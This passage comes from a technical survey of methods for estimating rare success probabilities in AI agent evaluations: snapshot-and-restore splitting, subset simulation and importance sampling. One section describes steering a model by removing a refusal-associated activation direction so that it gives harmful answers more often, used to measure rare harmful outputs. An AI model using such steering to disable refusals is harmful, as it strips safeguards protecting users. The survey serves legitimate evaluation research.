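This objection is much weaker for splitting with fixed levels, where the evaluator only needs a snapshot when an attempt first reaches a level. Twenty snapshots with 8 GB of memory each would take about 160 GB, plus the disks. Adaptive splitting chooses the levels afterwards, so the evaluator must save more snapshots, one each time an attempt reaches a new high.

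### How SPROUT saves and restores an attempt

*SPROUT* shows how an evaluator can avoid saving memory altogether. It runs each attempt in a small virtual machine and works as follows:

1. The agent writes a message with one or more commands. The scaffold runs them in order and waits for each to finish.
2. When the last command has finished, the software saves the changes to the disk, together with the conversation up to and including the results.
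3. To restore that moment, the software starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk and gives the agent the matching conversation.
4. Each copy writes its later changes to a separate layer, so copies cannot affect each other or the original.

The scaffold forbids background processes, so no program the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, and everything that must be saved is on the disk or in the conversation. Snapshots are small because each stores only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn.

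The software saves only between turns, not between commands within a turn. The agent chooses all of a turn's commands before the first one runs, so there is no conversation the model could continue from partway through the turn.

*TenonAgent* (2026), which frees memory by shutting down idle agents' machines, relies on similar conditions. Every action must run as a new process and finish completely, and everything that later actions need must be in designated directories. If an agent breaks these rules, for example by starting a server it will need later, the software leaves the machine running. An evaluator could use the same conditions to decide which states are safe to copy.

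Forbidding background processes changes the agent's task. An agent that would normally write plotting code while a model trains must wait for training to finish, and may run out of time. Splitting can still give an unbiased estimate, but only of the success probability under this restriction. The evaluator should include the restriction in the definition of the probability being estimated and apply it to any runs without splitting that are used for comparison.

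SPROUT saves only the environment and the context, so an evaluator who limits the time for an attempt must also save the time used so far. The experiments on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, ran offline, which avoided the problem of remote services, but the reproduction task needs the internet for its second route.

SPROUT is designed to produce successful attempts for training, and the way it chooses branches would bias a probability estimate. After an attempt fails, the same model reads the grader's feedback, chooses where to resume, and writes the first action of the new branch. Up to seven branches follow, and the search stops when one succeeds. With GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE, SPROUT solved 85.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.6% when branches resumed without the written first action.

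Neither figure is the success probability of one unaided attempt. Even the lower one counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and the model uses the feedback to choose where to resume. The paper says that these experiments do not measure unassisted performance. For splitting, an evaluator could keep the software that saves and restores attempts and replace the guided search with random draws from the attempts that reached each level. The software would allow this because it keeps saving and restoring separate from the search.

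### Restarting a commercial model

An evaluator outside the company that runs a model can restart the model only through the company's interface. The experiments with SPROUT show that this was possible in 2026 for at least two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers resumed both from earlier points in their conversations, including conversations with a first action that the model had written separately in its role as reviewer.

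Even if a company's interface accepts a saved conversation, the copy may not continue as the original would have. The company may hide some of the model's reasoning, which is part of the state if the model would have read it on its next turn. The evaluator should save everything the interface returns, including any encrypted reasoning, and send it back unchanged. The company might also update the model or its software between the original attempt and the copy. An evaluator can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version and running all the stages close together in time, but usually cannot check what the company changed.

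Restarting a model is also easier than finding out how likely its outputs were. In the SPROUT experiments, the researchers needed token probabilities for one of the comparison methods and could get them from only one of the five models, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. With the same access, an evaluator could have run splitting on all five models but calculated importance sampling weights for only that one.

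### A fault that gave no warning

Errors in restarting often produce no error message. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues found one such error in their own evaluation software (*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, 2026). Their method copies a game-playing agent's game at certain points, plays each copy forward for a fixed number of steps and continues from the best one. They measured the potential gain from this choice by subtracting the copies' average reward from the best reward.

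In one game, DoorKey, an episode lasts about 23 steps and the copies ran for 15, so most copies finished their episode within those 15 steps. The software then automatically started a new episode and added its rewards to those of the old one. This made the measured gain 2.19 instead of about 0.02. The researchers fixed the error by ignoring all rewards after the first episode ended, and recalculated their results. They warn that the fault produces no error message and gets worse as episodes become shorter relative to the copies' runs.

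The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a copy at M2 fails to match the figure, and the scaffold automatically restarts it from the snapshot for one more try. If the evaluator counts the copy as successful when either try succeeds, the measured rate for the last stage rises from 0.02 to 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. The estimate for the main route would then be about twice as high as it should be, though every log would look normal.

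### Why the starting states matter

Even an exact copy of a saved state gives a wrong estimate if it is the wrong state to start from. Splitting starts its copies from the entrance distribution, which is the distribution of states in which the agent's own runs first reach a given stage, while a milestone estimate usually relies on starting states prepared in advance.

Suppose that 10% of the agent's installations in the reproduction task are clean and 90% are poor. From a clean installation the agent trains the model with probability 0.41, and from a poor one with probability 0.01. The average is the familiar 0.05:

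0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05.

A careful engineer who prepares a start at M1 will probably produce a clean installation. Runs from it have a success rate of 0.41, about eight times too high. The milestone estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.02, or 8.2 in 10,000, whereas the true probability of success by the main route is 1 in 10,000. If the engineer prepared a poor installation, the estimate would be 2 in 100,000, five times too low.

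Using the agent's own installations removes this bias but adds noise. On average, 200 attempts from the beginning produce 20 installations, two of them clean. In 13% of repetitions of the evaluation, no installation is clean. Differences between installations alone give the measured success rate from M1 to M2 a relative error of about 54%, and making more copies does not reduce this error.

It might seem safer to take the starting states from attempts that later did well, since these are clearly usable. But 82% of the attempts that reach M2 had a clean installation, because clean installations succeed so much more often. Runs from a random selection of these states would succeed with probability

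0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.34,

nearly seven times the true rate. Zhao and colleagues prove the equivalent result for actions. If an agent's next action is drawn from those it takes in successful attempts, its chance of success rises on average by the variance of that chance over its usual actions, divided by the mean. Here that is 0.0144/0.05, or 0.29. They use this to help agents learn, but for an evaluator it is a bias.

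An evaluator who can only use prepared starts could build one of each kind and weight the results by how often the agent produces each. In this example, the clean start would get a weight of 0.1 and the poor start 0.9. The evaluator can estimate these weights by running only the first stage, which takes relatively little compute. This works only if the evaluator has recognised which differences between starts affect success.

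States saved from one agent may not suit another. López and Azarbahram suggest reusing saved states to compare how different policies cope from the same point. This comparison is fair, but if a newer model makes clean installations half the time, starting it from an older model's less clean installations will underestimate its success rate on the whole task.

### A case where two kinds of start disagreed

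The "agent script" task gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The agent had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Højmark and colleagues got only seven poor starting states for the second stage from 100 runs. They measured the second stage from these solutions, then again from a human-written one.

| Method | Estimated success probability |
|---|---|
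| 100 complete runs, with every milestone required | 0.010 |
| Milestone estimate from the agent's own solutions | 0.001 |
| Milestone estimate from a human-written solution | 0.043 |

The two milestone estimates, 0.043 and 0.001, differ by a factor of about 43, though the agent, the task and the first stage were the same. Dividing 0.043 by the success rate at the first milestone shows that the agent passed the second milestone more than half the time when it started from the human-written solution. The researchers' Bayesian formula gives 0.001 if no run that started from the agent's own solutions passed the second milestone.

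It is less clear which estimate was further from the truth. The value of 0.010 is based on a single success, and its 95% confidence interval, about 0.0003 to 0.054, contains both milestone estimates. The case is good evidence that the choice of starting states matters, but weak evidence about the size of either error.

Starting from the agent's own solutions was the right procedure, but seven was a small sample. If 10% of solutions were good, as in the installation example, a sample of seven would include no good ones about 48% of the time. Extra runs cannot make the human-written solution representative, however. Højmark and colleagues report that in their early experiments such solutions biased the agent's performance in both directions. A negative bias may arise because the agent has to continue from work it would have done differently.

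### Testing a restart procedure

An evaluator can test much of this before attempting a hard task. One simple check is to compare hashes of the saved and restored disks before the copy starts running. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of the files. SPROUT tested several ways of recognising when two attempts had reached the same state. Comparing full histories matched only 2 of 248 attempts, because details such as times and process numbers differed. Hashing the files matched 91 and took 79 milliseconds on average. A hash of the disk doesn't cover the context, the budget or any running processes, so the evaluator must compare these separately.

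Formal checks of the saving software may also help. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out a machine-checked contract for how workflow software should save, interrupt and resume its work. Even if the software meets such a contract, the evaluator could still fail to restore the agent's files or remote services.

The most direct test compares restored attempts with uninterrupted ones:

1. Choose a task that the agent completes about half the time and that uses the same kinds of state as the hard task. If the hard task involves remote services or long training jobs, the easier one should too.
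2. When an attempt reaches a chosen level, save it and let the original continue.
3. Restore one copy and let it continue with fresh randomness.
4. Repeat this for many attempts and compare the success rates of the originals and the copies.

If restoring works, the success rates of the originals and the copies should differ only by chance, but detecting a real difference can take hundreds of attempts. If the results are independent, an evaluator with 100 originals and 100 copies would usually miss a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%. With 400 of each, the chance of detecting it is about 80%. Comparing each copy with its own original makes a fall easier to detect, since the two start from the same state.

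Small errors in restoring an attempt matter because splitting restores attempts at every level. If each restore lowers the chance of success by 10% of its value, an estimate that involves nine restores will be about 61% too low. Because these errors compound, an evaluator can make them easier to detect by saving and restoring an attempt after every turn. If each restore lowers the chance of success by 1% of its value, 50 restores will reduce a 50% success rate to about 30%.

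Admoni and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, though for a different reason. In their main game, agents that were never copied earned an average reward of 32.09. When the software made seven copies at intervals and continued from one chosen at random, the average was 32.00. Copying and restoring therefore had little or no effect on the average reward in that game.

They also tested copies that shared the environment's randomness. The difference between the best copy and the average fell by 69%, and the proportion of decisions at which all copies earned the same reward rose from 58.5% to 84.8%. An evaluator can check for this similarity by restoring one state ten times and comparing the continuations. If a program's random number generator was running when the evaluator saved the machine's memory, each copy may need a new seed.

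Finally, the evaluator should run some copies that cannot succeed, for example after removing data the task requires and blocking every way to replace it. Any success recorded for these copies must come from a fault, such as a grader that accepts an old result or a scaffold that silently restarts the task.

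## Subset simulation and what it requires of an agent

Subset simulation also multiplies success rates across a series of levels, but every sample is a complete run from the beginning, not a restart from partway through an earlier attempt. It generates new samples by slightly changing the random inputs of earlier ones. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the method in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) to estimate how often engineered structures fail. One of their test cases was a five-storey building in an earthquake.

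The method needs a performance function, g, that takes a list of random inputs, such as the strength of the steel and the force of the ground at each moment, and returns a single number, such as how far the roof moves. The structure fails if this number exceeds a limit. Failure is the rare event, so it corresponds to an agent's success.

### The procedure

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the steps. With 1,000 samples per level and a pass rate of 10%, they are:

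1. Draw 1,000 independent sets of inputs and calculate g for each.
2. Put a threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st highest values of g, so that 10% of the samples pass it.
3. Make nine new samples from each of the 100 that passed. This gives 1,000 samples beyond the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new samples until at least 10% of the samples at a level are failures.
5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each threshold and the fraction of the last 1,000 samples that are failures.

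Step 3 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Starting from one of the samples that passed, known as a seed, the evaluator makes a chain of samples, each a random change to the one before:

- For each input, propose a nearby value. Accept it if it is at least as probable as the old value. If it is only 60% as probable, accept it with probability 0.6, and otherwise keep the old value.
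- Calculate g for the resulting set of inputs. If it is beyond the threshold, this set is the next sample. If not, the next sample is a repeat of the current one.

These rules keep the samples in the right proportions, because in the long run the chain moves from any set of inputs A to any other set B as often as from B to A. The seeds already follow the distribution of inputs beyond the threshold, so each later sample does too. But the samples in a chain are not independent. If the changes are too small, each sample is almost the same as the last. If they are too large, most candidates fall short of the threshold and the chain keeps repeating the same sample. Zuev recommends choosing the size of the changes so that 30% to 50% of candidates pass.

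In one of Zuev's examples, the rare event is that two standard normal variables add up to more than 9, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. A single run of subset simulation with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion. Plain Monte Carlo with that many samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

### Variance and bias

Correlation within the chains makes the variance larger than it would be with independent samples. If a stage has N samples and a true pass rate of pᵢ, the relative variance of the measured rate is

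(1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢN) × (1 + γᵢ).

The factor γᵢ is calculated from the correlations within a chain:

γᵢ = 2 × [(1 − 1/K)ρ(1) + (1 − 2/K)ρ(2) + … + (1/K)ρ(K − 1)],

where K is the length of a chain and ρ(k) is the correlation, for two samples k steps apart, between whether one passes the next threshold and whether the other does. With independent samples, γᵢ is 0. With chains of ten that never move, it is 9, so 1,000 samples are worth only as much as the 100 seeds. The formula treats separate chains as independent, which is optimistic when several seeds descend from the same earlier sample.

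Suppose the probability is 1 in 10,000, each level has 1,000 samples and a pass rate of 0.1, and γ is 2 for the chains. The procedure then has four levels. The first uses independent samples, so its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The other three have a relative variance of 0.027 each. If errors at different levels are uncorrelated, the total is 0.009 + 3 × 0.027, or 0.09, which gives a relative error of about 30%. The procedure uses 1,000 samples at the first level and 900 new ones at each of the other three, or 3,700 in total. Plain Monte Carlo with 3,700 samples has a relative error of about 164%.

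The errors may well be correlated, since each stage starts from samples of the previous one. If they were perfectly correlated, the stages' relative errors would add instead of their variances, giving a total relative error of about 59%.

The estimates can also be skewed. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated the procedure 500 times on a standard example and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed, though their logarithms were close to normal. A confidence interval should therefore be calculated from the logarithms. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) instead assigns probability distributions to the pass rates and calculates a distribution for their product, much as Phuong and colleagues did for milestones.

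Subset simulation also has a small bias, roughly proportional to 1/N, because it uses the same samples to set each threshold and to measure how many pass it. With 1,000 independent samples, a threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st highest values makes the estimate about 0.5% too high on average. With 100 samples and the same pass rate, the estimate is about 5% too high. Each further threshold adds to the bias, and correlated samples can make it larger. Breitung objects that the usual argument for ignoring the bias shows only that it vanishes for very large samples, without establishing how large they must be. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds in a pilot run and then using fresh samples for the estimate.

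### How the milestone estimate differs

Højmark and colleagues describe the two methods as similar because both multiply conditional probabilities, but subset simulation generates samples for later stages with Markov chains instead of starting from prepared or saved states.

If the Markov chains move freely, they have an advantage over splitting because they change the whole attempt, including the installation. A chain can therefore reach a clean installation even if it started from a poor one. Splitting can only copy the installations it already has, which in the earlier example sometimes included no clean one.

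The levels in subset simulation also differ from milestones because they are thresholds of a single function, so they are nested. Every sample that passes the third threshold has also passed the first two, and every failure has passed them all, so the product of the true pass rates is exactly the probability of failure. Milestones need not be nested, which is why the milestone estimate misses the route around M2 on the reproduction task.

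### Treating an attempt as a function of random numbers

To apply subset simulation to an agent, the evaluator has to describe an attempt as a function of random inputs. This is possible because a computer chooses each token with a random number. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each possible token, with lengths equal to their probabilities, then draws a number from the interval and takes the token whose section contains it. An attempt with 5,000 tokens is therefore a function of 5,000 random numbers and any randomness in the environment. Although each token depends on the ones before it, the random numbers are independent, as the method requires.

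The evaluator must be able to choose the random numbers used for sampling, or receive the token probabilities and do the sampling. This is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible through a company's interface. The environment must also start in the same state each time. Some randomness, such as network delays, may stay outside the evaluator's control if each new attempt draws it afresh from the same distribution. In that case, when a candidate attempt falls short, the evaluator must keep the recorded result of the old attempt rather than rerun it.

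The harder problem is that small changes to the random numbers don't produce small changes to the attempt. Moving a number slightly usually leaves it in the same section, so the token stays the same. When a token changes, the rest of the attempt is generated from different text, so all later token probabilities change. If the evaluator's changes alter each token with probability 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the first altered token is among the first 1,000 of the attempt's 5,000 tokens, and everything after it may be different.

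In the worst case, a candidate is no more likely to reach the next level than a fresh attempt, which reaches level 2 of the reproduction task with probability 0.0051. A chain that tries nine candidates would then have only a 4.5% chance of accepting any of them, so nearly every chain would consist of ten copies of its seed, and most of the 900 new attempts would be wasted. If an attempt takes an hour, the 3,700 samples in the worked example would take about 154 days of agent time.

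Changing only the later random numbers would make more candidates pass, because each would keep the original attempt's progress. But the early choices would then never change, so the method would lose its advantage over splitting. A compromise is to keep a successful trajectory up to a random point and regenerate the rest, as path sampling does.

Real agents may do better than the worst case, because many altered tokens only change the wording of a comment or the name of a file. An evaluator can check this by making candidates from a few dozen attempts that passed a level and counting how many of the candidates also pass it. Zuev recommends a rate of 30% to 50%. If only a few per cent pass, the chains will be of little use.

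### Thresholds that lead away from most failures

Even when its chains move well on a small scale, subset simulation can miss the region where most failures occur. Breitung gives an example with two independent standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, or if u₂ exceeds 5, which is about 110 times less likely. The performance function changes slowly with u₁ until u₁ reaches 3.5 and quickly after that, while it changes quickly with u₂ until u₂ reaches 2 and slowly after that. Samples with a high u₂ therefore look closest to failure for most of the way to the failure region.

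About 1% of all inputs pass the second threshold, and only about 1 in 100 of these leads toward the main failure region. Breitung used 500 samples per level, of which 50 pass the threshold and become seeds. On average, fewer than one of these seeds leads toward the main region. If none does, the later samples nearly always follow u₂, and the estimate is about 100 times too low. Breitung devised the example to break subset simulation, according to *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021), which uses it to test a different method.

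Breitung also argues that the estimate can depend on how the engineer writes the performance function, even when the same inputs cause failure in every version. When he rewrote the function for one of two components, he got an estimate of 2.87 in 10 million, though the true probability was still about 3.2 in 100,000. The rewritten function as printed would move the samples toward the right region, so he probably used a rescaled version. The argument still holds, because rescaling one component's function can change which samples pass the early thresholds without changing which inputs fail.

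Another of his examples has four equally likely failure regions. The samples reached all four in only 9 of 50 runs. They reached three in 29 runs, two in 11 and one in the remaining run. The four regions are mirror images of each other, so samples in any of them have the same chance of passing the next threshold, and losing a region doesn't change the estimated pass rates on average. These runs therefore don't support Breitung's inference that the method may systematically underestimate the probability. Losing a region matters when its pass rate at later levels differs from that of the others, as in the example with u₁ and u₂.

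Breitung recommends using subset simulation only when another method can verify the answer, since the output doesn't show when the samples have moved toward the wrong region. Engineers can sometimes check by searching directly for the most probable inputs that cause failure, but this search would be much harder for an agent that makes thousands of discrete choices.

People who work on the method know this problem well. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library for studying uncertainty, warns users about counterexamples from Breitung and from a 2014 book by Au and Wang. Breitung describes Au and Wang's example as one where the samples move in the right direction but have difficulty reaching the failure region. Au and Wang suggest looking for sudden bends in the curve of estimated probability against threshold. Breitung replies that this check wouldn't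 reveal the failures in his own examples.

Au also co-wrote the closest thing to a direct reply, *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, with Yang, Cao and colleagues. It re-examines how the method performs when the functions for a system's components are linear, exponential or rescaled, and proposes an improvement. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a branching version for cases where the chains fail to explore all the relevant inputs. Neither paper seems to have solved the problem, since Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failures with several dominant regions as a prominent challenge.

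The risk is probably greater for agents than for buildings, because the evaluator has to invent a score for an agent's progress, whereas a roof's movement is a physical quantity. Two evaluators might agree on which attempts reproduce the figure but score the failed ones differently. If one gives points for training a model and the other for searching for the authors' model, their thresholds will favour different routes, and with few runs each evaluator may miss the other's route entirely.

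### Uses on neural networks

Subset simulation is easier to apply to a neural network when the inputs are continuous. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers, using Markov chains that made small random changes to the input image. (For a fixed list of random inputs, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* treats adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation as the same method.) The chains can move gradually toward an error because a slightly different image usually gives a slightly different output, whereas text can't be changed in such small steps.

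*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* avoids the difficulty by changing the model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way from input to output. The paper estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next one, as follows:

1. Run the model on random inputs, record the activations just before the final output, and fit a probability distribution to them.
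2. Draw activations from this distribution and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest competitor.
3. Set a threshold, discard the activations below it and copy the others.
4. Change the copies with a Markov chain that uses the gradient of the fitted distribution to propose plausible activations, and reject any that fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the target token comes out ahead, then multiply the pass rates.

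The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input distributions, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They calculated the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in such a sample, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

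The strongest competing method combines parts of different activations as if they were independent, and it tends to overestimate the probability. Splitting had a lower average squared error in log probability for all three models. But when the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the competing method did better because its errors were usually overestimates. All the methods were imprecise for individual tokens, and the spread of their errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten.

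In tuning experiments, Markov chains that made purely random changes had about twice the loss of those that used the gradient, even with twice as many steps. The choice of distribution mattered more, since fitting a normal distribution instead of one with heavier tails typically made the loss about five times higher.

The method is unbiased only for the fitted distribution, and the real activations may follow a different one. The paper attributes some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails rather than to slow chains. The chains may also reach activations that don't correspond to any possible text.

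These results concern a single token, chosen without randomness, after an input of independent random tokens. An agent's attempt consists of thousands of sampled tokens with tool results in between, and a change to the activations behind one token gives no information about how the environment will respond. The paper leaves events that span a whole trajectory to future work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* comes closer to the agent setting because it runs Markov chains over complete texts, but each step requires generating text again, and the chains must still move between very different texts.

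## Importance sampling with a modified model

Subset simulation works poorly on agents because a small change to the random numbers can produce a completely different attempt. In importance sampling, the evaluator instead runs a modified model that succeeds more often, called the proposal, and weights each success to correct for the modification.

Let P(y) be the probability that the agent produces the trajectory y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. The success probability p is the sum of P(y) over all successful trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

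p = sum of P(y) = sum of Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), over all successful y.

The last expression is the expected score of a run from the proposal if a success scores its weight, w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and a failure scores 0. To estimate it, the evaluator runs the proposal n times, adds up the scores, and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased for any n.

The proposal must be able to produce every successful trajectory that the agent can, which statisticians call a support condition. If the proposal never produces one of these trajectories, that trajectory contributes nothing to the estimate, which is then too low on average. The proposal doesn't need to cover failed trajectories, because they score 0. A proposal that samples with a cutoff on unlikely tokens can easily break the condition if the agent has no cutoff.

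Suppose the proposal for the reproduction task is a modified model that installs the software with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, trains the model with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, and matches the figure with probability 0.5 instead of 0.02. Suppose also that passing a milestone depends only on the agent's own choices, and that the modified model makes every way of passing a given milestone more likely by the same factor. A success by the main route is then 5 × 10 × 25, or 1,250, times as likely as before, so its weight is 1/1,250, or 0.0008. The chance of going from M1 to success with the original authors' model stays at 0.001, so a success by that route is only five times as likely as before and has a weight of 0.2.

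On average, 600 runs would produce 75 successes by the main route and 0.3 by the other. The estimate would then average (75 × 0.0008 + 0.3 × 0.2)/600, or 2 in 10,000, which is correct. If the modified model never looked for the authors' model, the average would be 1 in 10,000, the same as for the milestone estimate.

### The perfect proposal

The estimate has no variance if every run succeeds and every success has the same weight. One proposal achieves this: the agent's own distribution conditioned on success,

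Q*(y) = P(y)/p if y succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

Every weight is then P(y)/Q*(y) = p, so a single run gives the exact answer. On the reproduction task, this proposal never fails. It always installs the software, then takes each route half the time, because each route accounts for half of the agent's successes.

An evaluator could build this proposal one token at a time by multiplying the agent's probability for each possible next token by

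(committor after the token)/(committor before it).

This makes a token more likely the more it improves the chance of success. But the committor is as hard to find here as in splitting, and calculating it directly is infeasible even for a small model. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

They also show how far an imperfect proposal falls short. Let r be the proposal's success rate. Then

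relative variance = (1/n) × ((1 − r)/r + χ²/r),

where χ² (the chi-square divergence) measures how far the mix of successes under the proposal differs from the mix under the agent. The first term is large if the proposal rarely succeeds, the second if it succeeds in the wrong ways.

In the example, r is about 0.126, so the first term is about 7. The second is about 494, because half of the agent's successes use the authors' model but only 1 in 250 of the proposal's do. With 600 runs, the relative error is about 91%. If the proposal also found the authors' model with probability 0.25 after installing the software, both routes would have the same weight, χ² would be zero, and the relative error would be about 7%.

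### How many runs a proposal needs

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the evaluator needs about e^D runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the perfect proposal Q* to the actual proposal Q. D is the average of ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over the agent's successful trajectories y, and is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

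They prove this in both directions. With e^(D + t) runs, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√(probability that ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) exceeds D + t/2).

If t is large, an estimate from e^(D − t) runs will probably be far below p. Both results are useful only if ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) is about the same for most successes. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that the upper bound is also loose. Reducing its first term to 10% takes 10,000 × e^D runs.

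In plain Monte Carlo, the proposal is the agent itself, so Q*(y)/Q(y) is 1/p for every success. Then D = ln(1/p) and e^D = 1/p. For the reproduction task, D is about 8.5 nats and e^D is 5,000, which matches the average number of runs per success.

The rule can fail when there are different ways to succeed. For the proposal that neglects the authors' model, Q*/Q is 4 on the main route and 1,000 on the route that finds that model. The average logarithm of this ratio is about 4.1, so the rule gives only 63 runs. With 600 runs, there is still a 74% chance that none finds the authors' model, in which case the estimate is usually about half the true value.

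*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the ratio of the estimate to p to converge to 1 as problems become steadily harder. A run that produces y adds w(y)/n to the estimate, or w(y)/(np) as a fraction of p. The ratio converges to 1 if and only if this fraction shrinks toward zero for trajectories drawn from the agent's successes. For plain Monte Carlo, w is 1, so the expected number of successes, np, must keep growing. In the example with 600 runs, a success by the main route contributes less than 1% of p, but a success with the paper's model contributes 167%. To make that fraction small, the evaluator needs many times 1,000 runs.

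### Why long attempts are costly

The divergence for a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the agent's successes, so small differences add up. Suppose the proposal differs from the perfect one by 0.01 nats per token, which is about the difference between choosing evenly between two words and choosing one of them 57% of the time. Over 5,000 tokens, the total is 50 nats, and the evaluator needs about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, runs. Plain Monte Carlo, which uses no proposal, needs only about 5,000 runs per success.

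The estimate of e⁵⁰ is rough. If the differences at separate tokens are roughly independent, the logarithm of Q*/Q has a standard deviation of about 10, so one standard deviation changes the estimate by a factor of about 22,000 in either direction. Even the low end of that range is an impossible number of runs.

To beat plain Monte Carlo on a task with p = 2 in 10,000, the proposal must keep the total below 8.5 nats, or 0.0017 nats per token on average. The best way to do this is to leave most tokens unchanged. In the earlier example, success requires 40 correct choices, and the agent makes each with probability 0.81. A proposal that raises each of these probabilities to 0.95 and changes nothing else succeeds about 13% of the time. All its successes have the same weight, and 600 runs give a relative error of about 11%. If the proposal also shifts the other 4,960 tokens by 0.01 nats each,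 the evaluator needs about e⁵² runs.

### Fitting a proposal to successes

The cross-entropy method chooses, from a family of possible proposals, the one with the smallest divergence D. This is the same as choosing the proposal that gives the agent's successes the highest average log probability. Since the evaluator has few or no successes from the agent itself, the method uses weighted ones:

1. Run attempts with a broad mixture of candidate proposals.
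2. Give each success the weight P(y)/Q(y), where Q is the mixture.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest weighted average of log probability over these successes.
4. Run the chosen proposal afresh to make the estimate.

If even the mixture never succeeds, the evaluator can start with an easier event. On the reproduction task, they could fit a proposal to attempts that install the software, use it to find attempts that train the model, and so on. The result depends on what the early attempts happen to contain. When Yang and colleagues tried a weighted version of the method on a small language model, two of the three target words appeared only once each in 64,000 samples from the fitted proposals. An unweighted version concentrated on the examples already found and gave severe underestimates.

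A low divergence guarantees a reasonable success rate, since Beh and colleagues prove that r is at least e^(−D). A high success rate doesn't guarantee a low divergence, because a model trained to succeed every time in one particular way could have a very large divergence.

### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues apply the cross-entropy method to harmful answers from language models. They get their proposals by steering, or changing a model's internal activations while it writes. They average the activations separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction makes the model refuse less often.

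The proposal has three settings: how much of the direction to remove, how much to mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original ones, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original model. Switching back limits how much the weights vary, because each token sampled from the original model contributes a factor of exactly 1. Angell and colleagues choose the settings on 10% of the requests and use the same proposal for all requests. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but also makes the weights more variable. For every model they tested, the settings chosen by cross-entropy gave the lowest squared error.

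With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at that level, because 10,000 plain samples then contain only one harmful answer on average, which gives the reference estimate a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests whose plain samples contained no harmful answers, so the remaining reference estimates at that level average about 1.6 times the true probability. Some of the method's estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and plain sampling could not confirm them.

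Mixing with the original model ensures that the proposal can produce everything the agent can, but mixing at each token gives little protection against large weights over a long attempt. With equal shares, each token's weight can be as large as 2, so the weight of a 5,000-token attempt can in principle reach 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. Mixing whole attempts is safer. If the evaluator uses the unmodified agent for a random tenth of the attempts, the mixture's probability for any trajectory is at least a tenth of the agent's, so no weight exceeds 10. The variance is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs, however bad the modified model is. The denominator of each weight must be the trajectory's probability under the mixture, whichever model produced the attempt.

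### Changing the model's weights

The method of Yang and colleagues, iterative unalignment, needs no examples of the event. It trains a small set of additional parameters that change the model's weights (here the numbers inside the network, not the correction factors). The training objective has two parts:

- A surrogate, which is a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log probability of that word at each position.
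- A penalty for moving away from the original model, calculated at every token from the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

The event stays rare under the proposal if the penalty is too large, but if it is too small, the proposal produces the event in only a few ways and the estimates are far too low. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training according to how unequal the weights are. After 300 training steps of 128 samples each, it freezes the proposal and draws new samples for the estimate.

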